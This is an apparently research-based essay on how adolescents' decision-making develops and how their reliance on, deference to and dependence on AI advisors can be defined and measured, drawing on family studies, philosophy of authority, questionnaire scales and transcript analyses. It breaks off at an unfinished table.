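Every year for nine years, Laura Wray-Lake, Ann Crouter and Susan McHale asked the parents in about 200 white American families who made the decisions in eight areas of their children's lives. According to Penn State's *Many factors contribute to adolescents' decision-making autonomy*, young people's say in decisions grew slowly from age 9 to 14 and quickly from 15 to 20. They had more say over schoolwork, appearance and social life than over health and curfews. At 18 to 20, they still made decisions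 about money and health with their parents. Consulting others about money at 19 is therefore a poor sign of dependence, since it was usual in these families.

The evidence on adolescents making decisions alone seems to conflict. Romich, Lundberg and Tsang (2008) note in *Independence Giving or Autonomy Taking?* that young adolescents who decide without their parents are more likely to become delinquent and less likely to finish school.

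By contrast, Qin, Pomerantz and Wang (2009), in *Are gains in decision-making autonomy during early adolescence beneficial for emotional functioning?*, found benefits. They questioned 825 American and Chinese children four times over two school years, starting at about age 12 or 13. In both countries, children who had more say in decisions at the start later functioned better emotionally. Gains over the two years predicted better emotional functioning more strongly in the United States, where such gains were normal. But the questions covered matters that children often regard as their own business, and a 13-year-old who does well with control of those may still do badly with control of everything.

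Part of the harm linked to early sole control may also come from the traits of the children who take it. Lundberg, Romich and Tsang (2007), in *Independence Giving or Autonomy Taking?*, studied 2,620 Americans aged 12 and 13. Impulsive children more often decided without consulting their parents, as did those with more aptitude for mathematics, while children with greater verbal ability shared more decisions. These patterns held when Lundberg and colleagues compared siblings, which removes the influence of stable factors they share, such as their parents' education. An impulsive child may both take control early and get into trouble later, even if the control does no harm. The benefits linked to joint decisions may have a similar explanation, because a child who is good with words may find it easier both to discuss things and to do well at school.

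The evidence therefore doesn't establish that deciding alone at an early age is harmful in itself, and it gives even less support to the idea that it trains judgement. It does suggest that joint decisions are more than a halfway stage between obeying and deciding alone. *Decision-Making by Children* found that quite different factors predicted shared and sole decisions, and Lundberg and colleagues interpret sharing as a way for parents to invest in a child's development.

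What a child learns from that investment is mostly conjecture. If Nadia's father says he would worry about closing off engineering, she hears a consequence she had missed and sees how someone else weighs it. She then has to explain why she disagrees. She could practise every step this way except deciding without support, and a parent can gradually leave that to her too. None of this happens if he announces the answer, and families often skip the discussion. *Parenting and Healthy Teenage Lifestyles* (Alonso-Stuyck, 2020) reports that when parents and adolescents disagree over who decides, they negotiate 20% of the time, the child gives in 30% of the time, and someone withdraws or changes the subject the other 50%. An AI advisor would therefore often replace silence or an order, and only sometimes a good conversation.

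### Does practice build the skill?

Teaching can improve decision-making. Parker and Weller cite an experiment in which lessons on decisions raised competence scores. They also describe a programme on managing emotions and setting goals for girls in foster care, who took part at about age 11. About five years later, these girls took better account of expected value than girls who had received only the usual services. Both results concern instruction, so they do not show that making everyday choices improves the skill.

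The evidence that practice itself improves decision-making is narrower. In the mouse experiment, people of all ages learned from repeated choices, but they learned only which holes to pick. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2012), in *Explaining Adult Age Differences in Decision-Making Competence*, found that some decision skills hold up in older adults even as quick reasoning declines, as one would expect if those skills drew on experience. Because the study compared adults, it is weak evidence of what a teenager gains from one more year of making choices.

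The worry about AI advisors also assumes that practice on ordinary choices carries over to unfamiliar ones, and that practice missed at 15 is hard to make up at 20. The family studies cannot settle either point because they measured emotional functioning, behaviour and schooling, not decision-making skill.

If the worry is right, small choices may matter most for practice. Nadia will drop physics only once, and she will never see how keeping it would have turned out. Adolescents choose lunch and clothes every day and see the results within hours, so these choices are much more like the task with the mouse. Kayla Chege, the student who left such choices to ChatGPT because they were mundane, may have been handing over the decisions she could most easily learn from.

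## Reliance, deference and dependence

Kayla Chege's questions about smoothies show that she relied on a chatbot, but not that she depended on it. Reliance means using advice in a decision, whether wisely or not. Deference means adopting an advisor's answer in place of one's own judgement. Dependence means deciding markedly worse, or feeling unable to decide, without the advisor. An adolescent who treats each answer as one opinion among several can rely on a chatbot every day without deferring to it.

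Whether someone has deferred or only taken advice depends on why they keep the belief. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions, and used it to ask what is wrong with letting others settle them. On his definition, people defer only if they go on believing something because someone else believes it. Suppose a chatbot tells Nadia, the 15-year-old who is thinking of dropping physics, to keep it so that engineering stays open to her. If she thinks it over and finds that she would hate to lose the option, she has not deferred, because the chatbot prompted her view but no longer sustains it. She has deferred if her only reason is that the chatbot said so.

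Howell also separates deferring in action from deferring in belief. He might wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about which shirt looks best. A teenager who lets a chatbot pick her lunch may likewise be deferring only in action, without changing her tastes or opinions.

A person who depends on an advisor may lack skill, confidence or both. Daniel, the pupil who gladly takes an AI advisor's suggestions, may lack the skill to decide without them. Ruth no longer trusts her own judgement, but she might choose well if someone made her try. Dependence is often harmless. Most people would choose medicines badly without a doctor or pharmacist, and few of them need to learn to choose well alone. Dependence matters for decisions that people will have to make, or ought to make, themselves.

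Three other ideas often appear in discussions of dependence on AI.

| Term | Meaning | How it can occur without dependence on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive offloading | Using something outside the head to reduce mental work | A pupil writes down the arguments for two courses so that she can weigh them herself |
| Emotional attachment | A bond with a particular chatbot or character | A boy misses a character he talks to, but never asks it what to do |
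| Addiction | Craving and loss of control that harm daily life | A girl cannot stop role-playing at night, but makes her own decisions |

Researchers do not use these words consistently. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* (Liu, Zhuang and Wang, 2026), a study of Chinese university students, reserves "addiction" for clinical signs such as craving and uses "dependence" for handing over one's thinking until one's own abilities decline. Other researchers use "AI dependency" for craving. A report that some share of teenagers are dependent on AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers measured. Dependence scales and studies of chat transcripts measure different things.

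### What attachment looks like

Character.AI is a site where people talk with invented characters and imitations of celebrities. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 Reddit posts about the site, written between January 2023 and April 2025 by users who stated or clearly implied that they were 13 to 17. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess", "attach" and "rely", so the posts describe teenagers who had trouble with the site or worried about it, and cannot show how common such trouble is.

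Namvarpour and colleagues compared the posts with six signs of behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, hurts to give up, conflicts with other things they value, and draws them back after they quit. The writers described frustration with their own use in 60 posts (18.9%), attachment to characters in 43 (13.5%) and relapse in 15 (4.7%). One teenager had spent 89 hours on a screen in a week, another skipped classes to chat, and a third could not sleep for fear that an update would delete a character they regarded as a lover.

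Very little of this concerns decisions. Advice from a chatbot appears in only one of the researchers' categories, which also includes reassurance and companionship and covers 13 posts. A teenager can therefore be in serious difficulty with a chatbot without needing its help to make decisions. Dependence on advice may still be common among adolescents, because people go to a companion site mainly for other things.

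Attachment to a chatbot also differs from dependence on its advice in how easily the chatbot can be replaced. One teenager tried similar apps but was unhappy at having to leave behind the character they cared about most. Ruth could switch to a different chatbot and be no worse off, provided it told her what to do. The remedies probably differ too. In 18 posts, teenagers said they used the site less once their social lives became busier, and one gave it up after finding a boyfriend. A boyfriend would not teach Ruth to trust her own judgement, and she might come to depend on his advice instead.

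Companionship may also cause harm even if it leaves users' decision-making unaffected. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. However, only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey, and those who dropped out may have fared differently.

The two problems can still occur together. One teenager on Reddit wanted to be able to deal with emotions without bots again, which describes dependence for comfort rather than decisions. Others had created characters to stand in for a missing or hostile parent. A teenager who asks such a character what to do may defer out of affection, as a younger child might defer to a real parent.

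### Letting AI think and thinking with AI

Offloading is an ordinary part of learning. *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* points out that students have always used books, calculators and one another. The paper sees the risk in handing over the work that makes up learning, such as making judgements and explaining choices. Nadia would run that risk if she had the AI weigh her priorities, but not if she had it look up entry requirements.

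*Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way people divide work with AI is related to how they later rate their own abilities. The study surveyed 589 adults three times, at two-week intervals. Their average age was 23.7. Most were Chinese university students, and 73 were young workers. "Dependent offloading" meant leaving the core thinking to AI, as in "I prefer to let AI generate the complete answer directly". "Autonomous offloading" meant using AI's suggestions as "a starting point for my own thinking". Dependent offloading differs from dependence because it is a way of doing a task, which even someone who uses AI twice a year can do.

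The two behaviors were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.08). The table shows how each correlated with later answers. All the correlations except −0.01 differed reliably from zero.

| Later answers | Dependent offloading | Autonomous offloading |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes tasks faster and easier (after 2 weeks) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| AI increasingly decides what matters in my tasks (after 2 weeks) | 0.38 | −0.01 |
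| I find it interesting to think problems through (after 2 weeks) | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| I could do similar tasks without AI (after 4 weeks) | −0.23 | 0.20 |
| I can reach sound conclusions independently (after 4 weeks) | −0.30 | 0.14 |

Both ways of using AI were associated with the same immediate benefit, but they had opposite associations with motivation and confidence. In their review, *Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence*, Fan, Li and Zhang (2026) concluded from this that harmful use is hard to detect. That is plausible, but Zhu and colleagues did not ask whether people could tell which way they were using AI. Their questions about benefit were about speed and effort, and a finished answer saves time whether or not the person learns from it.

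Dependent offloading was less strongly linked to letting AI decide what mattered among people who regularly checked their own understanding (β = 0.21) than among those who seldom did (β = 0.48), so checking seemed partly protective. It made no difference to the link between dependent offloading and lower motivation, possibly because noticing that a chatbot has done all the interesting work doesn't make the task less dull.

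The study cannot show that dependent offloading weakens judgement, because Zhu and colleagues measured confidence in judgement rather than judgement itself. They also measured it only at the end, so they could not tell whether confidence had fallen or been low from the start. The tasks involved study and work, not friendships or career choices. Applying the results to a 15-year-old adds more uncertainty, as it does for much of this research. Only eight of the 46 studies with original data in the review by Fan and colleagues included anyone under 18.

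### When deferring is reasonable

Accepting an answer without evaluating it is sometimes sensible. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for when one person has authority over another, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Normally, an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The directive then replaces their own weighing of the reasons rather than adding one more consideration to it. Raz's test is therefore a useful guide to deference, which also replaces one's own judgement with someone else's answer.

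In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) explains two further conditions. The authority must base its directives on the reasons that apply to the person, and acting on the best reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. Kirby also finds that Raz seems to require in some passages, but not in others, that people can reliably tell whether an authority meets the conditions.

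Nadia's reliance on an advisor for entry requirements is easy to justify, because the facts bear on her own plans, a good advisor is more likely to have them right, and she gains nothing by guessing. Relying on one to decide whether to drop physics is harder to justify. If she hasn't told a chatbot how miserable the lessons make her, it can't base its answer on her reasons, though it might give a better answer if she did.

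People should make some choices for themselves, even if someone else would choose better. The encyclopedia describes Alf, who would have better friendships if he followed the instructions of government psychologists. It may still be better for him to choose his friends using his own imperfect judgment. The same could be true of choosing a present for a parent. The 16-year-old who had ChatGPT write her messages to a boy may have sent better messages than she could have written, but part of the point of such messages is that they come from her.

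Raz was writing about the power to impose duties, which a chatbot does not have. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) describes Raz's reply to a case about a financial expert whose client would do well to follow her instructions. Raz held that the expert gives the client good reason to believe something about pension funds, but has no authority to tell him what to do. So Raz's test applies to AI advice only by extension. According to *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski makes a similar extension by defending a kind of authority over belief that parallels authority over action.

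In a passage that Kirby quotes from *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argued that people who follow an authority, take advice or use a technical device still rely on themselves, because they use their own judgement in deciding to do so. This is a good defence of Daniel if he has compared the chatbot's past answers with what his teachers say, but not of a pupil who cannot tell good advice from bad, which is one of the skills that adolescents are still learning.

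### Moral and personal questions

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring on moral questions even when the advisor is right. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* describes Melanie, who asks her knowledgeable friend Maggie whether eating meat is wrong. Maggie says it is, and Melanie adopts the view without hearing any arguments. This seems odder than taking Maggie's word about when a train leaves.

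One explanation of why moral deference seems wrong is that people cannot easily tell who is reliable about morality. A chatbot with an excellent record could solve that problem, but Howell argues that it is not the only one. People rightly defer to scientists whose work they cannot check, so difficulty in checking does not rule out deference in general. He also imagines someone who has lost all memory of their values and discovers that they used to think abortion was wrong. Taking up the belief again for that reason alone would seem strange, even though the person has no reason to suspect their former self of lying. Other philosophers argue that the deferring person lacks something, such as an understanding of why the act is wrong or the feelings that should go with that belief.

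How worrying deference is depends on what the advisor supplies. Howell distinguishes three cases, which Howell considers increasingly troubling. A person may defer on the facts behind a moral question, such as how much an animal can suffer. They may defer on how to apply values they already hold, as when a believer asks a priest whether honesty or respect for parents should come first. Or they may adopt a new value because the advisor holds it. An AI advisor can supply facts, apply existing values or introduce new ones in a single answer, and an adolescent whose values are still forming may not notice which it has done.

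The case against deference has limits. Howell accepts that young children must defer to become moral agents, so deferring can be part of how people acquire values. He also accepts that deferring may almost always be right when the alternative is a serious risk of doing wrong. Enoch (2014) defends deference more generally in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*. Suppose a 14-year-old has promised a friend not to tell anyone about the friend's plan to run away. If a chatbot tells her to inform an adult, she should do it even if she can't see why the promise no longer binds her. She can work on understanding why once her friend is safe.

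The case for deferring is therefore strong where the advisor supplies facts or where a mistake would hurt someone, and weak where a choice is supposed to express what the adolescent cares about. For ordinary decisions that fit neither description and that an advisor would make slightly better, the main argument against deferring is that the adolescent needs practice making decisions.

### What practice costs

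An invented example shows what this argument has to assume. A pupil faces a series of similar decisions, each with a better and a worse option. An AI advisor picks the better option 85% of the time. The pupil's own judgement is right 60% of the time at first, and improves by one percentage point with each decision she makes herself, up to a limit of 80%. Over 20 decisions, the expected numbers of correct choices are:

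Following the advisor: 20 × 0.85 = 17.0

Deciding alone: 0.60 + 0.61 + … + 0.79 = 13.9

She therefore makes 3.1 fewer correct choices while practising. Practice also raises the accuracy of her own judgement to 80%, while a pupil who always followed the advisor is still at 60%. She is then 20 percentage points more likely to choose correctly on each later decision without usable advice, so she makes up the loss after about 16 such decisions (3.1 / 0.20 = 15.5).

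That result assumes that the other pupil never catches up. If he learns just as quickly once he has to decide alone, her advantage shrinks from 20 points to 19, then 18, and disappears after 20 decisions. It then adds up to only 2.1 correct choices, too few to make up for what she lost by practising. Early practice is worthwhile only if learning is harder later or mistakes become more harmful. If each later mistake does one and a half times as much harm as an early one, the 2.1 choices are worth about 3.15 early ones, just enough to make up for the loss.

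Mistakes probably do become more serious with age, since a bad lease at 22 matters more than a bad lunch at 15. This is also a reason to practise on small decisions, where 3.1 mistakes do almost no harm. It is much less certain that learning becomes harder. The example also treats practice and advice as alternatives, but some people may combine them and avoid most of the harm by making up their own minds before they ask, then following the advisor where they disagree with it.

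### If advice is always available

One objection is that the pupil will always have an advisor. If so, she has no reason to practise in this example, because even her best judgement is worse than the advisor's. If one in ten later decisions lacks usable advice, she needs about 155 decisions to make up for the extra mistakes she made while practising, still assuming that the other pupil stays at 60%. If one in a hundred lacks it, she needs about 1,550. People who gave up long division for calculators similarly assumed they would always have one, and they were mostly right.

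The possibility of losing access altogether is a fairly weak objection to this reply. Teenagers on Reddit lost characters they were attached to, and Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. A particular character may be irreplaceable, but someone who wants advice about a course or a quarrel can usually find another chatbot.

Available advice is not always useful. A 15-year-old whose friends are urging her to get into a car with a drunk driver could consult an advisor on her phone, but she may have only seconds to answer and may not want to be seen asking. Adolescents' judgement matures latest in heated situations like this one. In other cases, such as Alf's friendships, the advisor may have a good answer that the person has reason not to follow blindly. Good advice also depends on what the person wants, and someone who has never worked that out cannot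 tell the advisor.

Skill is useful even when the advisor is available, because it helps people notice the advisor's mistakes. Suppose a pupil forms her own view of 100 decisions before seeing the advice, the advisor gets 15 wrong, and her mistakes are unrelated to the advisor's. If she is right 60% of the time, she disagrees with the advisor 43 times, and it is wrong in 9 of those cases. If she is right 80% of the time, she disagrees 29 times, and it is wrong in 12. In both cases, she should still follow the advisor if she has to choose at once. But if she could take each disagreement to a teacher who always knew the answer, improving from 60% to 80% would raise her correct choices from 94 to 97, and she would consult the teacher less often.

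The benefit would be smaller if Ruth and the chatbot tended to make the same mistakes, which could happen if she had learned most of what she knew from it. It would also shrink as advisors improved. The reply is therefore strongest for decisions where the answer can be checked and there is time to ask, and weakest for those that are urgent or depend on the person's values. In either case, Ruth benefits from better judgement only once she is willing to use it.

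## How dependence on AI advice can be measured

Researchers have so far mostly asked people whether they feel unable to decide without an AI advisor. To establish whether people decide markedly worse without one, researchers have to take the advisor away. Other researchers have measured how far advice moves people's answers, or searched records of conversations for users who hand over their judgement. The choice of method matters for someone like Ruth, because a questionnaire could reveal her doubts about her own judgement, while a test of her choices might show nothing wrong.

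### Questionnaires

A dependence questionnaire, or scale, is a set of statements that people rate by how much they agree. Its developers write more statements than they need, test them on a large sample and use factor analysis to find groups of statements that people answer similarly. They then check that the scores are consistent, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. Researchers generally want an alpha of at least 0.7. They may also give the scale to the same people twice to see whether their scores stay similar. Good results on both checks show that the scale measures something consistently, but it could be measuring enthusiasm for AI rather than dependence on it.

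Goh (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence dependency*, developed the Generative AI Dependency Scale, which treats dependence as something close to an addiction. According to *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026), the version Goh published with two colleagues rests on six studies of 1,333 people in the United States and Singapore. The developers began with 30 statements based on research into internet and smartphone addiction and kept 11. Three concern preoccupation with AI, four harm from using it, and four distress at losing access. They left out tolerance, an addict's need for larger and larger doses, because it differs from getting more out of AI as one becomes better at using it. Internal consistency (alpha) was 0.92 to 0.93, and scores a week apart agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

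At least one of the 11 statements is about decisions: "My decisions are often influenced by generative AI." Li, Zhang and Yang (2026) quote it in *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students*, from the version they gave to 982 Chinese students. Daniel, who gladly takes a chatbot's suggestions, would agree with it, and so would anyone else who often takes good advice from AI. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency* quotes another Chinese survey's statement on distress, which describes getting "frustrated or irritable" when AI is unavailable. A student who loses access the night before a deadline might feel that way and still be able to finish the work alone.

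Alkan and colleagues tested a Turkish version of the scale on 640 adults, 48 of whom did not use AI. They found that the statements worked the same way for users and non-users, and counted this in the scale's favour. But people who never use AI cannot depend on it, so it is unclear what their answers about losing it mean. Alkan and colleagues also say that the scale still needs testing with adolescents and has no established cut-off score. Without one, the scale can show that one group scores higher than another, but not what share of either group is dependent.

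In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) doubted that dependence on large language models should be understood as addiction, since people may use them for non-pathological reasons. Their 12-statement scale separates instrumental dependency, which is relying on AI for decisions and mental work, from relationship dependency, which is treating it as a companion. They tested the scale on 526 British adults who already used these models, with an average age of 28. They used half of the responses to identify the two groups of statements and the other half to confirm them. Alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.84 for the instrumental statements and 0.91 for the relationship statements.

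The instrumental half comes closest to measuring dependence on advice. The table gives its six statements in shortened form, with the average rating for each on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The last column gives invented examples of people who could agree with a statement without being dependent.

| Statement | Average rating | Who could agree without being dependent |
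|---|---|---|
| I feel less confident deciding without it | 3.3 | A pupil who knows that the chatbot is better informed about university entry |
| I lose track of the time I spend on it | 3.4 | A pupil who enjoys writing stories with it |
| Tasks are more rewarding with it | 4.0 | Almost anyone who likes using it |
| I use it for decisions I could make myself with some effort | 3.8 | A pupil who wants a second opinion |
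| It is my go-to for help with decisions | 3.9 | A pupil who asks it first and then makes up her own mind |
| I feel uneasy deciding without it | 2.8 | A pupil whose choice depends on facts she can't find elsewhere |

Ruth would probably agree with the statement about unease and Daniel would not, but he could still score fairly high by agreeing with the other five. Yankouskaya and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong, so what they call dependency is often closer to reliance. Their figures also imply a correlation of about 0.71 between the two kinds of dependency, so people who treat AI as a companion will often score high on the instrumental half too.

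Yankouskaya and colleagues started with 26 statements, including eight that a dependent person should disagree with. Some of these were about managing without AI, with labels such as "same performance without" and "equally certain". The researchers removed seven of the eight because the answers to them did not fit the rest. Reversed statements often confuse people, so this was reasonable, but it left nothing in the scale about how well people decide alone. The scale may also be less consistent in other samples. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, which also used the scale, alpha was 0.79 for the instrumental half and 0.63 for the relationship half.

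Other researchers use the same words for different things. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) defines "instrumental" reliance as using AI for outlines and summaries, and contrasts it with "dependent" reliance, which includes accepting AI output by default. Zhang, Leng and Xu count more frequent AI use as a sign of dependence in itself. They also ask people to rate whether frequent use has made them lazy thinkers, which requires respondents to know what caused a change in themselves. In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) found that their five statements measured emotional dependence in the same way across school stages in a sample of 5,855, but the scale does not cover dependence on AI for decisions.

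Because of such differences, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, recommends treating reliance, trust and dependency separately. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, a nine-week study of people writing in a second language, notes that changes in dependency scores do not show whether someone can write independently. Such changes also do not show whether someone can make decisions independently.

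### People who call themselves dependent

One way to check a scale is to give it to people who already consider themselves dependent. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, recruited through a newsletter for Microsoft interns and an online research panel. Of the 290 participants, 74 agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent on chatbots. All participants also rated statements from several existing scales, though not from the two described above.

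The 74 people who called themselves dependent scored higher than the others on many statements but still tended to disagree with them. On "I rely too much on AI chatbots", rated from 1 to 4, their median answer was 2, compared with 1 among the rest. On a statement about being unable to bear losing access, the median was the lowest possible answer in both groups. The scales could therefore rank people to some extent, but treating agreement as the sign of dependence would have missed most of those who called themselves dependent.

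The content of the scales may explain much of this. The statements were about lost sleep, neglected activities, damaged relationships and failed attempts to cut down, and none of the dependence statements mentioned making a decision. But when participants described their chatbot use in their own words, they often talked about decisions, such as where to eat and what to do about work and health. One felt a need to talk to a chatbot before deciding anything. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. A scale based on addiction would suit these users less well than the teenagers on Reddit who could not stop talking to their Character.AI characters.

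But when a scale and a person's own description disagree, either could be wrong, because calling oneself dependent doesn't prove dependence. The questionnaire reminded participants that people depend on glasses to see, so some may have meant only that they found chatbots very useful. Milton and colleagues did not test whether the 74 made worse decisions without AI.

People who called themselves dependent on chatbots differed from the others more in how often they used a chatbot than in how long each session lasted. They typically used one several times a day, and the others several times a week, but the typical session was equally long in both groups. Self-described dependence had a correlation of 0.53 with frequency of use and only 0.17 with session length. Milton and colleagues point out that some US states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours. A teenager who asks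 thirty quick questions a day about what to wear, eat and say would never see that warning.

Frequency of use is still not an adequate measure of dependence. Participants described dependence partly as constant use, so those who used chatbots most may have called themselves dependent for that reason alone. Among the British adults, how often, where and how they used AI together explained only 16% of the variation in instrumental dependency. In the survey by Li and colleagues, two-thirds of the students used AI for learning almost every day, yet the average dependency score was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale.

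Researchers can also compare what people report with what they do. Nanyang Technological University's *Measuring Undergraduate Students' Reliance on Generative AI during Problem-Solving* describes a scale whose developers compared high-scoring groups' answers with their chat histories. According to *Beyond AI Literacy*, the scale distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Chat histories are useful for checking whether use is reflective or thoughtless, because students who accept answers without thinking may not notice that they do.

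### How far advice moves people

Experiments on advice usually have people give an answer, see the advice and then answer again. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Nadia guesses that 40% of pupils who drop physics regret the decision. A chatbot puts the figure at 60%, and she changes her estimate to 55%. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. A negative weight would mean she moved away from it.

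The measure becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the chatbot had said 42% and Nadia had then settled on 44%, the weight would be 2, although she had hardly changed her mind. If the chatbot had said 40%, the same as her first estimate, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers therefore need to choose questions on which people are likely to differ clearly from the advisor.

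Giving advice a high weight can make an estimate more or less accurate. Nadia's move from 40% to 55% has a weight of 0.75 whatever the true figure is. If the true figure is 58%, the move reduces her error from 18 points to 3, but if it is 42%, the move increases her error from 2 points to 13. The weight also doesn't show why she moved. She may have accepted the number because it came from the chatbot, which would be deference, or because she found the chatbot's reason convincing. An experimenter could distinguish these by giving some pupils only the number and others the number with reasons, or by later withdrawing the advice to see who keeps the new estimate.

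The procedure also makes people form a view before they see any advice. Outside the laboratory, Ruth asks first and may have no estimate of her own. Making her give one could even help her by providing some of the practice she normally skips. If she gave the advice little weight in such an experiment, that would therefore be weak evidence of how she behaves at home. To measure that behavior, researchers would have to let pupils choose when to consult the advisor and count how often they do so before attempting an answer.

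### Telling good advice from bad

Using AI advice well means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues call appropriate reliance. To measure it, they look at cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's, and calculate how often the person switches when the AI is right and how often they keep their first answer when that answer is right.

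Two hypothetical students, Ben and Leila, each make a series of choices between two options, one of which is right. Each initially disagrees with the AI on 20 choices, and the AI is right on 12 of these. Ben always switches to the AI's answer. Leila switches on 11 of the 12 choices where the AI is right and on 2 of the 8 where it is wrong.

| | Ben | Leila |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
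| Good advice followed | 12 of 12 (100%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Own right answers kept | 0 of 8 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Right in the end | 12 | 17 |

Leila got 17 right by following 11 good recommendations and keeping 6 right answers of her own. She did well because she could tell good recommendations from bad, not simply because she followed less advice. A student who followed 13 of the 20 recommendations at random, the same number as Leila, would expect to get 10.6 right, which is fewer than Ben. A student who never followed the AI would get 8.

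The value of this skill depends on how accurate the advisor is. If the AI were right on 19 of the 20 disagreements, Ben would get 19 right by following every recommendation. Leila would get 18 if she followed 17 of the good recommendations and rejected the bad one. As AI advisors become more accurate, following them blindly may produce better results than judging each answer, at least on questions of fact. An experiment with many planted errors can show who can spot a mistake, but it will exaggerate the harm blind trust does in everyday life.

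Researchers also need to know the right answer to measure appropriate reliance, and for many of an adolescent's decisions they can't. They can check a chatbot's claim about which university courses require physics, but not its advice on whether Nadia should keep physics, because that depends on how much she wants a career in engineering. They can avoid this problem by having pupils choose on behalf of an invented person with stated priorities, as in the decision-rules task used to test decision-making competence. This method tests whether pupils can apply a given set of values but doesn't show whether they know their own.

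### What transcripts show

Transcripts record advice that people sought for their own reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. The team used software that summarises patterns without revealing what individual users wrote. The study does not separate adolescents from other consumers.

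Sharma and colleagues looked for "situational disempowerment", their term for when a person believes false things about their situation, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what a user really values or does afterwards, they rated mainly the potential for each of these outcomes. The examples in the table are invented.

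| Category | What the conversation could lead to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | False beliefs | A chatbot confirms a boy's unfounded belief that his classmates are plotting against him |
| Value judgement distortion | Judgements that are not the user's own | A girl asks whether her friend is a bad person and accepts the verdict |
| Action distortion | Actions that don't fit the user's values | A boy sends an apology that a chatbot wrote and that he doesn't mean |

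Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treated as a risk factor for disempowerment rather than a form of it. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle or health and wellness. Adolescents also seek advice on these subjects, so an average that includes technical questions probably understates the risk in the conversations most relevant here.

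Some of the patterns closely resemble dependence on advice. In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, including emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. They kept coming back to ask what to say next. In another, users addressed the AI with titles such as "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Some users regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The 16-year-old Brazilian who had ChatGPT write to the boy she liked did something similar on a smaller scale, but a transcript of her request would not show whether she later regretted it.

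Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. This is a reason for caution about surveys in which teenagers say that a chatbot's advice helped them, since people may like an answer they should have questioned. The higher ratings could also mean that many people want someone else to decide. Moderate or severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, but they mention that the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

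For privacy reasons, the researchers examined each conversation separately, but dependence develops over many conversations. If a pupil asks every morning what to wear and every evening how to answer her friends, each conversation may look harmless. Researchers could detect more by following consenting users over time to see whether they start asking about smaller and smaller matters or stop mentioning ideas of their own.

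Even that would not measure skill, because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a situation, not by what the person can do. Someone short of time who lets an AI misstate their opinion in a public comment is disempowered, even if they could have written the comment themselves. Conversely, they do not count losing the ability to navigate by the stars as disempowering for someone who has satellite navigation. A pupil who follows good advice for years and forgets how to compare two courses might therefore never appear in their figures.

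This definition is also harder to apply to adolescents, because it treats values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations. If a 14-year-old adopts a chatbot's view of loyalty, the transcript would not show whether she is abandoning her own values or forming them.

### A combined test for adolescents

A test of adolescents' dependence on advice would need to measure at least four things: how much advice they follow, how well they tell good advice from bad, how well they decide without advice, and how willing they are to decide alone. In one possible design, pupils make 60 choices, in three rounds of 20, for invented people with stated priorities. One character might need a bus pass and care more about a short journey than about price. Another might want to keep a friendship more than to win an argument.

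In the first round, pupils decide without an advisor. In the second, they answer, see an AI's recommendation and can then change their answer. The experimenters make sure some of the recommendations are wrong. In the third, pupils choose before each decision whether to ask the AI. This round uses types of decision on which the pupil is at least as accurate as the AI, and the experimenters tell pupils beforehand how often they and the AI have been right on similar decisions.

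| Measure | How to calculate it | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
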